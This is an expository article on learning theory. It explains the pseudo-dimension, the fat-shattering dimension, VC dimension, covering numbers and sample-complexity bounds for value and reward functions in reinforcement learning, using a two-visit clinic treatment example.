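# Pseudo-dimension and fat-shattering dimension as measures of complexity for value and reward functions in reinforcement learning

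## What has to be learned, and how is success measured?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) takes an action, observes a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices. Many methods use a limited number of examples to estimate real-valued quantities, such as the reward to expect from an action or the total reward that will follow from a situation. The pseudo-dimension and the fat-shattering dimension measure how rich a set of real-valued functions is. This matters because a richer set of candidate estimates generally takes more examples to search reliably. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) asked how much data an agent must collect to learn successfully, and compared this with the older question of how many examples an ordinary prediction problem takes.

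### A clinic as a decision process

Suppose a clinic sees each patient twice. At each visit, a doctor reads the patient's record, picks a treatment, and later notes a recovery score between 0 and 1. The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S (here the possible records), a set of actions A (the treatments), transition probabilities P (the chance of each next record given the current record and treatment), a reward function r(s, a) with values in [0,1], and a horizon H (the number of steps, here two). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, with a patient's health as the state and the choice of medication as the action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the record must contain everything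 in the patient's past that is relevant to the future.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A policy's value function gives the expected total reward from a state onwards when the clinic follows that policy. Its Q-function gives the expected total reward when the clinic takes a given first action in a state and follows the policy afterwards. Both functions refer to the best policy unless the text names another.

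The reward function and the Q-function can recommend different treatments. Suppose a record is either mild or severe, and the clinic can give a drug or wait. For a mild patient, waiting has an expected score of 0.8 and the drug 0.6. For a severe patient, waiting has an expected score of 0.4 and the drug, because of its side effects, only 0.3. But the drug gives a severe patient a 70% chance of a mild record at the second visit, against 20% for waiting. Nothing follows the second visit, so waiting is the best choice there, and the values are 0.8 for a mild record and 0.4 for a severe one. At the first visit the next step counts too:

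Q(severe, drug) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.98

Q(severe, wait) = 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.88

A doctor who looked only at the immediate score would wait, but the Q-function gives the drug a higher value. Both numbers come from a Bellman backup, which adds the reward to the expected best value at the next step.

If each reward lies in [0,1], the total over H steps is at most H, and dividing by H brings it back into [0,1]. For problems with no fixed end, a reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by β^t, where β is a discount factor below 1. The total is then at most 1/(1 − β), which is 100 when β = 0.99.

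### Why a table runs out

The Q-function of this toy clinic is a table of eight numbers, one for each visit, record and treatment. Real records are harder to fit into a table. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* sorts intensive-care patients into 750 clusters and divides the doses of two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), into five bins each, which gives 750 × 25 = 18,750 state-action pairs. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* also clusters hospital records into discrete states, with a single yes/no decision each day. Its only reward comes at the end of the stay, and is +100 if the patient leaves hospital alive and −100 if the patient dies. Clustering makes a table possible, but two patients in the same cluster get the same estimate even if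 their records differ.

Without the clustering, twenty yes/no entries already allow 2²⁰ different records, more than a million, and a single continuous measurement allows infinitely many. Even for the simpler task of estimating the value of one fixed policy in every state, Chen and colleagues' bound for a table grows in proportion to the number of states. If no two patients have the same record, a table entry filled in for one patient doesn't help with any other.

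Instead of a table, we can choose a function from a class F, a set of candidate real-valued functions fixed in advance. F might contain every weighted sum of twenty features of the record and treatment. An outcome for one patient then shifts the estimates for all similar patients. This approach assumes that some function in F describes recovery well. If none does, no amount of data will produce a good estimate.

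Once a function class is chosen, much of the decision problem becomes curve fitting. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the value-based approach as predicting the expected reward to go for each state and action, then choosing the action with the highest prediction. In a clinic that sees each patient once, this means predicting a patient's recovery score from their record and treatment.

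### Loss, risk and sample complexity

Here an input x is a record together with a treatment, and y is the observed outcome. The theory assumes that the m examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) are independent draws from one distribution. The clinic satisfies this if its patients come from a stable population and it assigns treatments by a fixed rule, such as a coin flip. Successive visits of the same patient are not independent. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, treat individual transitions as independent draws anyway and describe this as a standard simplification. They also point out that the number of examples matters so much in medicine because accurate simulators of patients are hard to build, so the data have to come from real people.

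A loss function measures the error of a single prediction. The absolute loss, or ℓ1 loss, is |f(x) − y|, and the squared loss, or ℓ2 loss, is (f(x) − y)². A prediction of 0.7 for a patient who scores 0.4 has an absolute loss of 0.3 and a squared loss of 0.09.

Squared loss is more common in reinforcement learning, but absolute error can give a tighter bound on lost reward. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward lost by acting on the predictions is at most a sum of two mean absolute errors, one for the actions of the best policy and one for the actions of the learned policy. Root mean squared errors also give a bound, but never a smaller one. For example, if a function is exactly right for 99% of patients and off by 0.5 for the rest, its mean absolute error is 0.005 and its root mean squared error is 0.05.

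The errors in this argument are distances from the expected reward, but a learner can compute only distances from the outcomes it has observed. When outcomes are noisy, the prediction that minimizes those observed distances may not be the expected reward, because absolute loss is smallest at the median outcome, not the mean.

The true error, or risk, of a function f is its expected loss on a fresh example, L(f). The learner cannot compute L(f), but it can compute the average loss on the sample, L̂(f). Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the function in F with the smallest L̂(f).

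How good that pick can be depends on what F contains. In the realizable setting, F includes the true function, which gives the expected outcome for every input. A stricter form also requires noise-free labels, so that some function in F has zero loss. This form describes a clinic poorly, because patients with identical records recover differently. The agnostic setting does not assume that F contains the true function, and the learner aims only to come close to the best function in F, which may itself be poor.

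The sample complexity m(ε, δ) is the smallest number of examples with which some learning method can, for every distribution and with probability at least 1 − δ, return a function whose risk is at most ε above the lowest risk in F. The accuracy ε allows for small errors, and the failure probability δ allows for unrepresentative samples, such as a month in which every patient happens to have the same illness.

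### The bound for a finite class

Suppose F contains M functions with values in [0,1]. Begin with a single function f, chosen before any data arrive. Its losses on the m examples are independent numbers in [0,1] with mean L(f), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray:

P( |L̂(f) − L(f)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

The function that ERM picks depends on the sample, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. Among a thousand bad functions, one may fit the sample by luck, and ERM selects the function that fits best. We therefore need a bound that holds for all M functions at once. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that the sample average differs from the expected value by more than t for at least one function in F is therefore at most 2M exp(−2mt²).

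Now set t = ε/2 and ask that this probability be at most δ. Solving for m gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2M/δ) / ε²

which is of the order (log M + log(1/δ))/ε². With that many examples, every sample average lies within ε/2 of the true risk, with probability at least 1 − δ. This property is uniform convergence, and it settles the matter for ERM. Let f̂ be the function ERM picks and f* the best function in F. Then

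L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + ε/2 ≤ L̂(f*) + ε/2 ≤ L(f*) + ε

The middle step holds because f̂ has the smallest average loss on the sample, and the outer steps use uniform convergence.

| Candidates M | Accuracy ε | Failure probability δ | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3,501 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 2,902 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8,478 |

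A thousand times as many candidates requires only about 65% more patients, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of M. Doubling the accuracy by halving ε quadruples the sample.

The strict realizable setting needs far fewer examples. A function with risk above ε has a nonzero loss on a fresh example with probability greater than ε, so it has zero loss on all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ exp(−εm). By the union bound, m ≥ ln(M/δ)/ε examples therefore suffice. For a thousand candidates at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 100 patients, compared with 2,120 under the agnostic bound.

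If each entry of the intensive-care table is rounded to one of ten levels, there are 10 to the power 18,750 possible tables. The natural logarithm of that number is about 43,000, so the same formula gives a bound of about 8.6 million examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For a weighted sum with twenty weights, each rounded to one of ten levels, the bound is just under 10,000. These are upper bounds, and a better analysis might lower either, but the gap between them shows how much the learner gains by committing to a smaller class.

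### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

If the weights can be any real numbers, M is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. If each weight is stored in 64 bits, a class with one weight has at most 2⁶⁴ members, and the formula gives about 9,600 examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With 32-bit numbers it gives about 5,200. But the difficulty of predicting recovery surely does not depend on the number format, so M must be the wrong measure of it.

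For yes/no functions, it is better to count the patterns of answers they produce on the data than the functions themselves. Take the rules "treat if blood pressure is at least a", one for each real number a. There are infinitely many of these half-lines, but on m patients with different blood pressures they produce only m + 1 patterns of yes and no, because only the position of the cut in the ordered list matters. Two rules with the same pattern have the same average loss on those patients.

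This is enough to make the union bound usable, with the help of a second, imaginary sample of the same size. If some function's average on the real sample is far from its true risk, then its averages on the two samples are probably far apart too. That difference depends only on the function's values at 2m points, so the union bound has to cover only the patterns of values on those points.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of functions determines whether the number of patterns stays small. A class shatters a set of points if its functions produce every possible pattern of yes and no on them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Half-lines shatter any single point, but they cannot accept the lower of two points and reject the higher, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals ("treat if blood pressure is between a and b") shatter two points but not three,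 because no interval contains the outer two and excludes the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)ᵈ patterns on m points once m exceeds d + 1, where e ≈ 2.718 is Euler's number. This bound is polynomial in m, while the number of possible patterns is 2ᵐ. On 100 points, for example, intervals produce 5,051 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible patterns. The dimension d then replaces log M in the agnostic sample complexity, which has upper and lower bounds of the order (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

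The lower bound is easiest to understand when d is infinite. For any sample size m, the class then shatters some set of 2m points, so the labels of the m points in the sample don't constrain the labels of the others. No method can learn such a class. The number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate whether d is infinite. For example, the rules "yes if sin(θx) is positive" have a single parameter θ but infinite VC dimension.

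Recovery scores and Q-values are real numbers, so counting patterns no longer gives a useful measure of complexity. The constant functions, which predict the same score for everyone, take infinitely many values at a single patient, yet finding a good constant is about the easiest learning problem there is. We can recover yes/no answers by fixing a threshold at each point and asking whether a prediction lies above or below it. But we then have to decide whether a prediction that clears its threshold by 0.001 should count as much as one that clears it by 0.3. The pseudo-dimension counts both, while the fat-shattering dimension counts only those that clear the threshold by a chosen margin. Which of them replaces the VC dimension for real-valued outputs?

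## What do the pseudo-dimension and the fat-shattering dimension measure?

Both dimensions count shattered points, as the VC dimension does, after comparing each prediction with a threshold.

Take m inputs x₁, …, xₘ and give each its own threshold, r₁, …, rₘ. The class F pseudo-shatters the inputs if, for some choice of thresholds, every one of the 2ᵐ ways to label the inputs high or low has a matching function f in F:

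f(xᵢ) > rᵢ wherever the label is high, and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ wherever it is low.

The thresholds stay the same for all the patterns, while f may differ between patterns. The pseudo-dimension, Pdim(F), is the size of the largest set that F pseudo-shatters. It is infinite if F pseudo-shatters sets of every size.

The constant functions have pseudo-dimension 1. They shatter one patient with a threshold of 0.5, because some constants lie above 0.5 and others below it. They cannot shatter two patients with thresholds r₁ ≤ r₂, because making the first patient low and the second high would require a constant that is at most r₁ and also above r₂. The class is infinite, but its pseudo-dimension is the same as that of the half-lines. For functions that take only the values 0 and 1, the pseudo-dimension is the VC dimension.

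Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, count a prediction exactly at the threshold as low, and Bartlett and Tewari, in *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics*, count it as high. The choice does not affect which sets of inputs can be shattered. Shattering m inputs takes only 2ᵐ functions, one for each pattern. At each input, half of these functions must be high and half low, and under either convention every high value is larger than every low one. Because there are finitely many values, we can put the threshold midway between the smallest high value and the largest low value, where no ties occur.

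### The region below a graph

The pseudo-dimension of F is the VC dimension of the class of regions below the graphs of its functions. The region below the graph of f contains all pairs (x, r) with r < f(x), so (xᵢ, rᵢ) lies in it exactly when f(xᵢ) > rᵢ. If F pseudo-shatters x₁, …, xₘ with thresholds r₁, …, rₘ, the regions therefore shatter the m pairs (xᵢ, rᵢ).

The converse holds because the inputs in a shattered set of pairs are all different. The same input cannot appear with two thresholds, since no function can be above the higher threshold at that input while staying at or below the lower one. Pdim(F) therefore equals the VC dimension of the regions.

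Any method for bounding a VC dimension therefore also works for the pseudo-dimension. For example, Bartlett and Tewari count the arithmetic operations needed to compute a function in their class, then apply an existing bound on the VC dimension in terms of that count.

### Lines shatter two inputs but not three

Suppose the clinic predicts a recovery score from one measurement x, such as blood pressure, and F contains all functions f(x) = a + bx. For any two different inputs, F contains a line through any chosen pair of heights. If both thresholds are 0.5, the four lines that take the value 0.4 or 0.6 at each input produce all four patterns of above and below, so F pseudo-shatters any two different inputs.

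Now take three inputs x₁ < x₂ < x₃ and any thresholds. The middle input is a weighted average of the outer ones, x₂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₃ with λ between 0 and 1, and for a line the heights average in the same way:

f(x₂) = λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₃)

Let r̄ = λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₃ be the same weighted average of the outer thresholds. If r₂ ≥ r̄, the pattern low, high, low is impossible, because low values at the ends imply f(x₂) ≤ r̄ ≤ r₂. If r₂ < r̄, the pattern high, low, high is impossible, because high values at the ends imply f(x₂) > r̄ > r₂. In either case the three points cannot be shattered, so Pdim(F) = 2.

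Kearns and Schapire describe the definition geometrically. The heights of f at m inputs are the coordinates of one point in m-dimensional space, with the thresholds as the origin. F pseudo-shatters the inputs if the points for all f in F together reach all 2ᵐ orthants, which are the four quadrants of the plane when m = 2. Lines cannot pseudo-shatter three inputs because their points form a plane in three-dimensional space, and a plane never meets all eight orthants.

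Rounding a and b to 64 bits leaves a subset of the lines, and a subset cannot shatter more inputs than the whole class. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most 2 in any number format. A class of M functions also has pseudo-dimension at most log₂ M, because shattering m inputs takes at least 2ᵐ different functions. For the lines with 64-bit a and b, this bound is 128.

### Adding a margin

The lines with heights 0.4 and 0.6 would have served equally well with heights 0.4999 and 0.5001. The fat-shattering dimension excludes such narrow differences. For a scale γ > 0, the class F γ-shatters x₁, …, xₘ if thresholds r₁, …, rₘ exist such that every pattern has a function f in F with

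f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ wherever the label is high, and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ wherever it is low.

The fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) is the size of the largest set that F γ-shatters. It is a function of γ, whereas the pseudo-dimension is a single number.

The class of all lines a + bx has fat(γ) = 2 at every scale γ, because a line can take any two values at two different inputs, however far apart those values are. If we bound the coefficients, fat(γ) depends on the scale. Let x lie between −1 and 1, a between 0.3 and 0.7, and b between −0.3 and 0.3, so that all predictions fall in [0,1].

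The lines can shatter two inputs at margins up to γ = 0.2. One example is x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1 with both thresholds at 0.5. The flat lines at heights 0.7 and 0.3 give high-high and low-low. The line 0.5 + 0.3x has heights 0.2 and 0.8 at the two inputs, which gives low-high, and 0.5 − 0.3x gives high-low. All four lines are at least 0.2 from the threshold at both inputs.

No pair of inputs does better, and the reason depends on where the inputs lie:

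- If x₁ and x₂ are on opposite sides of 0, compare the high-high line with the low-low line. At both inputs the first is at least 2γ above the second, so the same holds at 0, which lies between them. At 0 the two lines differ only in a, and so by at most 0.4. Hence γ ≤ 0.2.
- If both inputs are on the same side of 0, they are at most 1 apart. The low-high line must be at least 2γ below the high-low line at x₁ and at least 2γ above it at x₂. The difference between the two lines therefore changes by at least 4γ over a distance of at most 1, while their slopes differ by at most 0.6. Hence γ ≤ 0.15.

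Predictions for a single input vary most at x = 1 or x = −1, where they range from 0 to 1. The largest possible margin is therefore 0.5, with the threshold at 0.5. So fat(γ) is 2 for γ up to 0.2, 1 for γ above 0.2 and up to 0.5, and 0 for larger γ. The pseudo-dimension of the bounded class is still 2.

### How the two dimensions are related

If F γ-shatters a set, it also pseudo-shatters that set with the same thresholds, because a function that is at least γ above or below a threshold is also above or below it. Therefore fat(γ) ≤ Pdim(F). F also shatters the set at every smaller margin, so fat(γ) never increases as γ grows.

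As γ goes to 0, fat(γ) tends to Pdim(F). Suppose F pseudo-shatters d inputs, and pick one function for each of the 2ᵈ patterns. At each input, there is a gap between the smallest value above the threshold and the largest value below it. If we move each threshold to the middle of its gap and let γ be half the width of the narrowest gap, then F γ-shatters the d inputs. This γ is positive because there are only d gaps. Kearns and Schapire also state that if the pseudo-dimension is at least d, then F shatters some d points at some positive width.

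If Pdim(F) is finite, fat(γ) therefore equals it for every sufficiently small γ, as it does for the bounded lines when γ is below 0.2. The proof doesn't show how small γ must be, because the gaps can be arbitrarily small. If Pdim(F) is infinite, fat(γ) grows without limit as γ shrinks, but it may still be finite at every fixed γ.

The non-decreasing functions are a natural example. Kearns and Schapire introduce them with the share of people who would call someone of height x tall, which should never fall as x rises. Suppose a class of all non-decreasing functions with values in [0,1] γ-shatters d inputs x₁ < … < x_d. For each neighbouring pair, some function must be high at xᵢ and low at xᵢ₊₁. Since the function does not decrease,

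rᵢ + γ ≤ f(xᵢ) ≤ f(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ rᵢ₊₁ − γ

so neighbouring thresholds are at least 2γ apart. The lowest threshold is at least γ and the highest at most 1 − γ, which leaves room for at most 1/(2γ) thresholds. Thresholds at γ, 3γ, 5γ and so on reach this number, because the high value at one input then equals the low value at the next. So fat(γ) is 1/(2γ) rounded down: 5 at γ = 0.1, and 50 at γ = 0.01. The pseudo-dimension is infinite, and yet Kearns and Schapire have an efficient algorithm that learns the class.

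### Changing the units of the outputs

Applying the same strictly increasing function g to every prediction does not change the pseudo-dimension. The order of the values at each input stays the same, so if a threshold separates the high values from the low ones before g is applied, a threshold also separates them afterward. The converse holds for the same reason.

The fat-shattering dimension depends on distances as well as order. If we multiply all outputs by c > 0, every margin is also multiplied by c, so the new class has the same dimension at scale cγ as the old one had at scale γ. In reinforcement learning with rewards in [0,1] and β = 0.99, the discounted total reward can be as high as 100. Dividing by 100 brings the Q-functions into [0,1], but a margin of 1 in the original units then becomes 0.01. Comparisons of the fat-shattering dimensions of two classes of Q-functions should therefore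 use the same units for both.

A nonlinear g changes different margins by different factors. Squaring, for example, is strictly increasing on [0,1]. It moves the values 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.0025 and 0.0225, so the largest possible margin between them shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01. It moves 0.85 and 0.95 to 0.7225 and 0.9025, so the margin there grows from 0.05 to 0.09, and no single change of scale compensates for both effects.

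Adding a fixed function f₀ to every function in F changes neither dimension, because we can add f₀(xᵢ) to each threshold. If part of the reward is known, such as the price of a treatment, the learner can therefore subtract it from every candidate reward function without changing either dimension.

Invariance also helps when we move from predictions to their losses. If the outcome y is always 0 or 1, such as death or survival, the absolute loss is f(x) when y = 0 and 1 − f(x) when y = 1. The second only reverses the order of predictions, so the class of loss functions (x, y) ↦ |f(x) − y| has the same pseudo-dimension as F. Kearns and Schapire prove this for the squared loss and note that their argument relies on outcomes of 0 and 1. With a graded recovery score, the loss falls and then rises as f(x) increases, so it neither preserves nor reverses the order of predictions.

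### Functions with tiny values

Let F contain every function with values in [0, η], where η is small, such as 0.001, and let the set of inputs be infinite. Let every threshold be η/2. However we label any finite set of inputs as high or low, F contains a function equal to η at the high inputs and 0 at the low ones, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite.

To γ-shatter even one input, F must contain a function whose value there is at least r + γ and another whose value is at most r − γ. These values are at least 2γ apart, and no two values in [0, η] are more than η apart. So fat(γ), which is infinite for γ up to η/2, is 0 for any larger γ.

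The learning problem is trivial if an error of 0.001 is acceptable. Any two functions in F differ by at most η at every input, so their absolute losses also differ by at most η, and the learner can pick a function without looking at any data. Kearns and Schapire make the same point with the class of all functions that take only the values 1/2 − w and 1/2 + w. This class shatters the entire domain, but the constant 1/2 is within w of every member. They conclude that any lower bound on the number of examples must account for the width of shattering.

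The same thing happens with less artificial classes, such as a sensible model with a small arbitrary part added. Suppose the clinic adds a correction between 0 and 0.001 to each bounded line, looked up by the patient's identification number. If the number of patients is unlimited, the corrections alone make the pseudo-dimension infinite.

The corrections have only a slight effect on the fat-shattering dimension. If line plus correction is at least r + γ for some threshold r, then the line alone is at least r + γ − 0.001. If line plus correction is at most r − γ, so is the line alone. The line is therefore at least γ − 0.0005 above the threshold r − 0.0005 in the first case, and at least that far below it in the second. So the corrected class at scale γ has at most the dimension of the plain lines at scale γ − 0.0005. For γ above 0.0005 and up to 0.2, this gives fat(γ) = 2, the same as without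 the corrections.

The fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) never exceeds Pdim(F), but it is not necessarily the better measure. A sample bound that uses it has to allow for an error related to γ, so the number of examples depends on the tradeoff between fat(γ) and this error.

### Origins, and a factor of two

Kearns and Schapire credit the pseudo-dimension to Pollard, Haussler and others. They cite Pollard's 1984 book *Convergence of Stochastic Processes* and a 1992 paper in which Haussler extended the theory of learning yes/no functions to general loss functions. Pollard was studying when sample averages converge for a whole class of functions at once.

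Kearns and Schapire introduced shattering with a margin to learning theory. They were studying functions that give the probability of a yes/no event, such as rain tomorrow, and used it to prove a lower bound on the number of examples. They called it "w-shattering", where w is the width, and left open how to prove upper bounds that depend on the width. The name "fat-shattering" came later. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, trace the idea further back to approximation theory, where Tikhomirov attributed it to earlier work by Kolmogorov.

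The standard textbook account of both dimensions is Anthony and Bartlett's *Neural Network Learning* (2009, first published in 1999). Levy and Mansour (2022) cite it in *Learning Efficiently Function Approximation for Contextual MDP*, where they apply the two measures to reinforcement learning. In their model, each context, such as a patient's record, determines a different Markov decision process. Each state-action pair has its own class of functions that map the context to an expected reward. Levy and Mansour's bounds depend on the largest pseudo-dimension or fat-shattering dimension among these classes.

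Papers define the margin differently. Many require a distance of γ on each side of the threshold, as above. Aiyer and colleagues and Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, require γ/2 on each side, so that γ is the full distance between a high value and a low one. The advantage is that, for a class of functions with values 0 and 1, the fat-shattering dimension equals the VC dimension at scale 1 instead of at scale 1/2.

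| Work | High means | Low means | Dimension at scale γ, in the notation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Tewari | at least r + γ | at most r − γ | fat(γ) |
| Kearns and Schapire | above r + γ | below r − γ | fat(γ), except possibly where it drops |
| Aiyer and colleagues | at least r + γ/2 | at most r − γ/2 | fat(γ/2) |
| Alon and colleagues | at least r + γ/2 | at most r − γ/2 | fat(γ/2) |

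The strict inequalities in Kearns and Schapire change the fat-shattering dimension only at the exact scales where it drops. For the bounded lines, they lower it from 2 to 1 at γ = 0.2 and from 1 to 0 at γ = 0.5.

The factor of two can change the dimension from 0 to infinity. Take all functions with values in [0, 0.1] on an infinite domain, at scale 0.08. With a margin of 0.08 on each side, the class cannot shatter even a single input, so its dimension is 0, but with a margin of 0.04 on each side it shatters every finite set of inputs, so its dimension is infinite. A 2026 theorem that uses the smaller margin and assumes a finite dimension at scale 0.08 therefore does not apply to this class, even though fat(0.08) = 0 with the larger margin.

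## How does a finite dimension become a number of samples under absolute loss?

The bound for a finite class depends on the number of functions M, which is infinite for most useful classes. The standard proof therefore chooses finitely many functions such that every function in the class is close to one of them, and applies the union bound to those. Anthony and Bartlett give the proof for squared loss. The version below uses absolute loss, which simplifies one step.

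### Covering the class

Fix n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and measure the distance between two functions by their average gap:

dist(f, g) = (1/n) Σ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|

A cover of radius ρ is a finite set of functions such that every f in F is within distance ρ of at least one of them. The covering number N(ρ, n) is the size of the smallest cover on the n inputs that make this size largest. For the constant functions with values in [0,1], the constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a cover of radius 0.1.

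The cover can stay small because the distance is an average over patients. The half-lines, treated as functions that step from 0 to 1 at some blood pressure, have pseudo-dimension 1 and produce n + 1 patterns on n patients with different blood pressures. Moving the step past one patient changes the function only at that patient, so the average distance between the two functions is 1/n. One step function is therefore within 0.1 of all those whose step is at most n/10 patients away, and about five of them cover the class however large n is. A cover that had to be close at every patient would need all n + 1 patterns, because any two of them differ by 1 somewhere.

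Haussler proved in 1995 that this happens for every class with a finite pseudo-dimension d:

N(ρ, n) ≤ e(d + 1)(2e/ρ)ᵈ

The bound is of the order (C/ρ)ᵈ for a constant C and does not depend on n. For the constant functions at ρ = 0.1, it gives 296 when five functions are enough, so its constants are larger than necessary, but its growth in proportion to 1/ρ is correct for this class.

Anthony and Bartlett prove a slightly weaker version with a short argument. They pick as many functions from F as possible such that any two are more than ρ apart, and call their number K. These functions form a cover, because any function in F more than ρ from all of them could have been added. The rest of the proof bounds K.

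Draw k of the inputs at random, and for each one draw a threshold at random from [0,1]. If two functions are more than ρ apart on average, a random threshold at a random input falls between them with probability at least ρ. All k thresholds fail to separate them with probability at most (1 − ρ)ᵏ ≤ exp(−ρk). With k = ln(2K)/ρ, this is 1/(2K), so by the union bound each function has at least an even chance of a pattern of highs and lows that no other function in the collection shares. The expected number of patterns is therefore at least K/2. But the pseudo-dimension limits the number of patterns to (ek/d)ᵈ, by Sauer's lemma. Since k grows only with the logarithm of K, this is a limit on K itself:

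K ≤ 2((2e/ρ) ln(2e/ρ))ᵈ

Haussler's bound removes the logarithm inside the bracket. According to Alon and colleagues, Dudley gave an earlier bound with this logarithm in 1978, and Haussler's proof has since been simplified. For yes/no functions, Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy give a short proof in *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017).

### From predictions to losses

ERM compares losses, so we need a cover for the losses |f(x) − y|. For any outcome y, the triangle inequality gives

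| |f(x) − y| − |g(x) − y| | ≤ |f(x) − g(x)|

If two functions predict 0.7 and 0.6 for a patient, their losses differ by at most 0.1, whatever the patient's score is. A cover of F with radius ρ therefore gives a cover of the losses with the same radius. This avoids the problem that graded outcomes caused for the pseudo-dimension of the losses. It also allows noisy outcomes, although noise affects which function has the smallest risk.

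Squared loss needs a finer cover than absolute loss. The difference between two squared losses has absolute value |f(x) − g(x)| × |f(x) + g(x) − 2y|. The second factor can be as large as 2 when predictions and outcomes lie in [0, 1], and 2B when they lie in [0, B]. For absolute loss, the corresponding factor is at most 1 for any B.

### A second sample and random swaps

The cover and the averages we want to control both depend on the inputs in the sample, but Hoeffding's inequality applies to functions chosen before the random draw. The imaginary second sample from the VC argument solves this problem.

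Suppose that some function f has a sample average L̂(f) that differs from its true risk L(f) by more than t, and that we draw m further examples. If m ≥ 4/t², the new average for f is within t/2 of L(f) with probability at least 1/2, in which case the two averages differ by more than t/2. The probability that some function's sample average differs from its true risk by more than t is therefore at most twice the probability that some function's two averages differ by more than t/2.

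For each i, we toss a fair coin and, if it lands heads, swap the i-th example of the first sample with the i-th example of the second. All 2m examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping doesn't change any probability. We can therefore fix the 2m examples, choose a cover for them, and only then toss the coins.

We take a cover of radius t/8 on the 2m inputs and replace f with the nearest function g in the cover. This changes the 2m losses by at most 2m × t/8 = mt/4 in total. Each average is over m examples, so the difference between the two averages changes by at most t/4. If the averages for f differ by more than t/2, the averages for g differ by more than t/4.

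For a single g, the difference between the averages is (1/m) Σ ±cᵢ, where the coins decide the signs and each cᵢ is at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds t/4 with probability at most 2 exp(−mt²/32). The union bound over the cover, with the factor of 2 from the second sample, gives

P( some f in F has |L̂(f) − L(f)| > t ) ≤ 4 N(t/8, 2m) exp(−mt²/32)

The covering number replaces M. Haussler's bound on it does not depend on m, so the exponential factor dominates once m is large enough.

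### What uniform convergence gives ERM

As with a finite class, if every function's average loss on the sample is within t of its true risk, the true risk of the function f̂ that ERM picks is at most 2t above that of the best function f*, because the sample averages for f̂ and f* can each be off by up to t.

The excess risk of ERM can reach the full 2t. If two functions have true risks 0.30 and 0.40, and t = 0.05, both sample averages can be 0.35, and ERM may pick the worse function, with an excess risk of 0.10. To guarantee an excess risk of at most ε, we set t = ε/2, which requires four times as many examples as t = ε. Fewer examples can be enough, because only f̂ depends on the sample. The function f* is fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality for one function controls its average, and Anthony and Bartlett's proof allows it only ε/6 of the total error.

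An infinite class may have no function that attains the smallest sample average, but a function within ε′ of the smallest is enough and adds ε′ to the error. Bartlett and Tewari use the same argument to choose a policy by its simulated reward. If all estimates are within ε of the true values, the chosen policy is at most 2ε + ε′ below the best in its class. Their functions are discounted totals, which can reach 100 when β = 0.99. The sample size grows with the square of this range, so it is 10,000 times what it would be for values in [0,1].

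With t = ε/2 and Haussler's bound, the number of examples that suffice for absolute loss is

m ≥ (128/ε²) ( d ln(32e/ε) + ln(4e(d + 1)/δ) )

### The two textbook bounds

Without the constants, this is the bound in Anthony and Bartlett's Theorem 19.2:

m = O( (1/ε²) (Pdim(F) ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) )

Theorem 19.1 is the corresponding result for the fat-shattering dimension:

m = O( (1/ε²) (fat(ε/256) ln²(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) )

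Both theorems are for squared loss. Anthony and Bartlett credit an absolute-loss version of the second theorem to a 1996 paper by Bartlett, Long and Williamson. Levy and Mansour quote both bounds in this form and use them for both squared and absolute loss when they estimate rewards in contextual MDPs.

For a pseudo-dimension of 10, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first formula gives 100 × (10 × 2.30 + 3.00), or about 2,600 samples, ignoring constant factors. Halving ε quadruples 1/ε² and raises the logarithm from 2.30 to 3.00, which increases the result roughly fivefold, to about 13,200.

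| Bound, for dimension 10 and δ = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-dimension, without constants | 2,600 | 13,200 |
| Pseudo-dimension, with the constants derived above | 966,000 | 4.2 million |
| Fat-shattering dimension, without constants | 5,600 | 37,100 |

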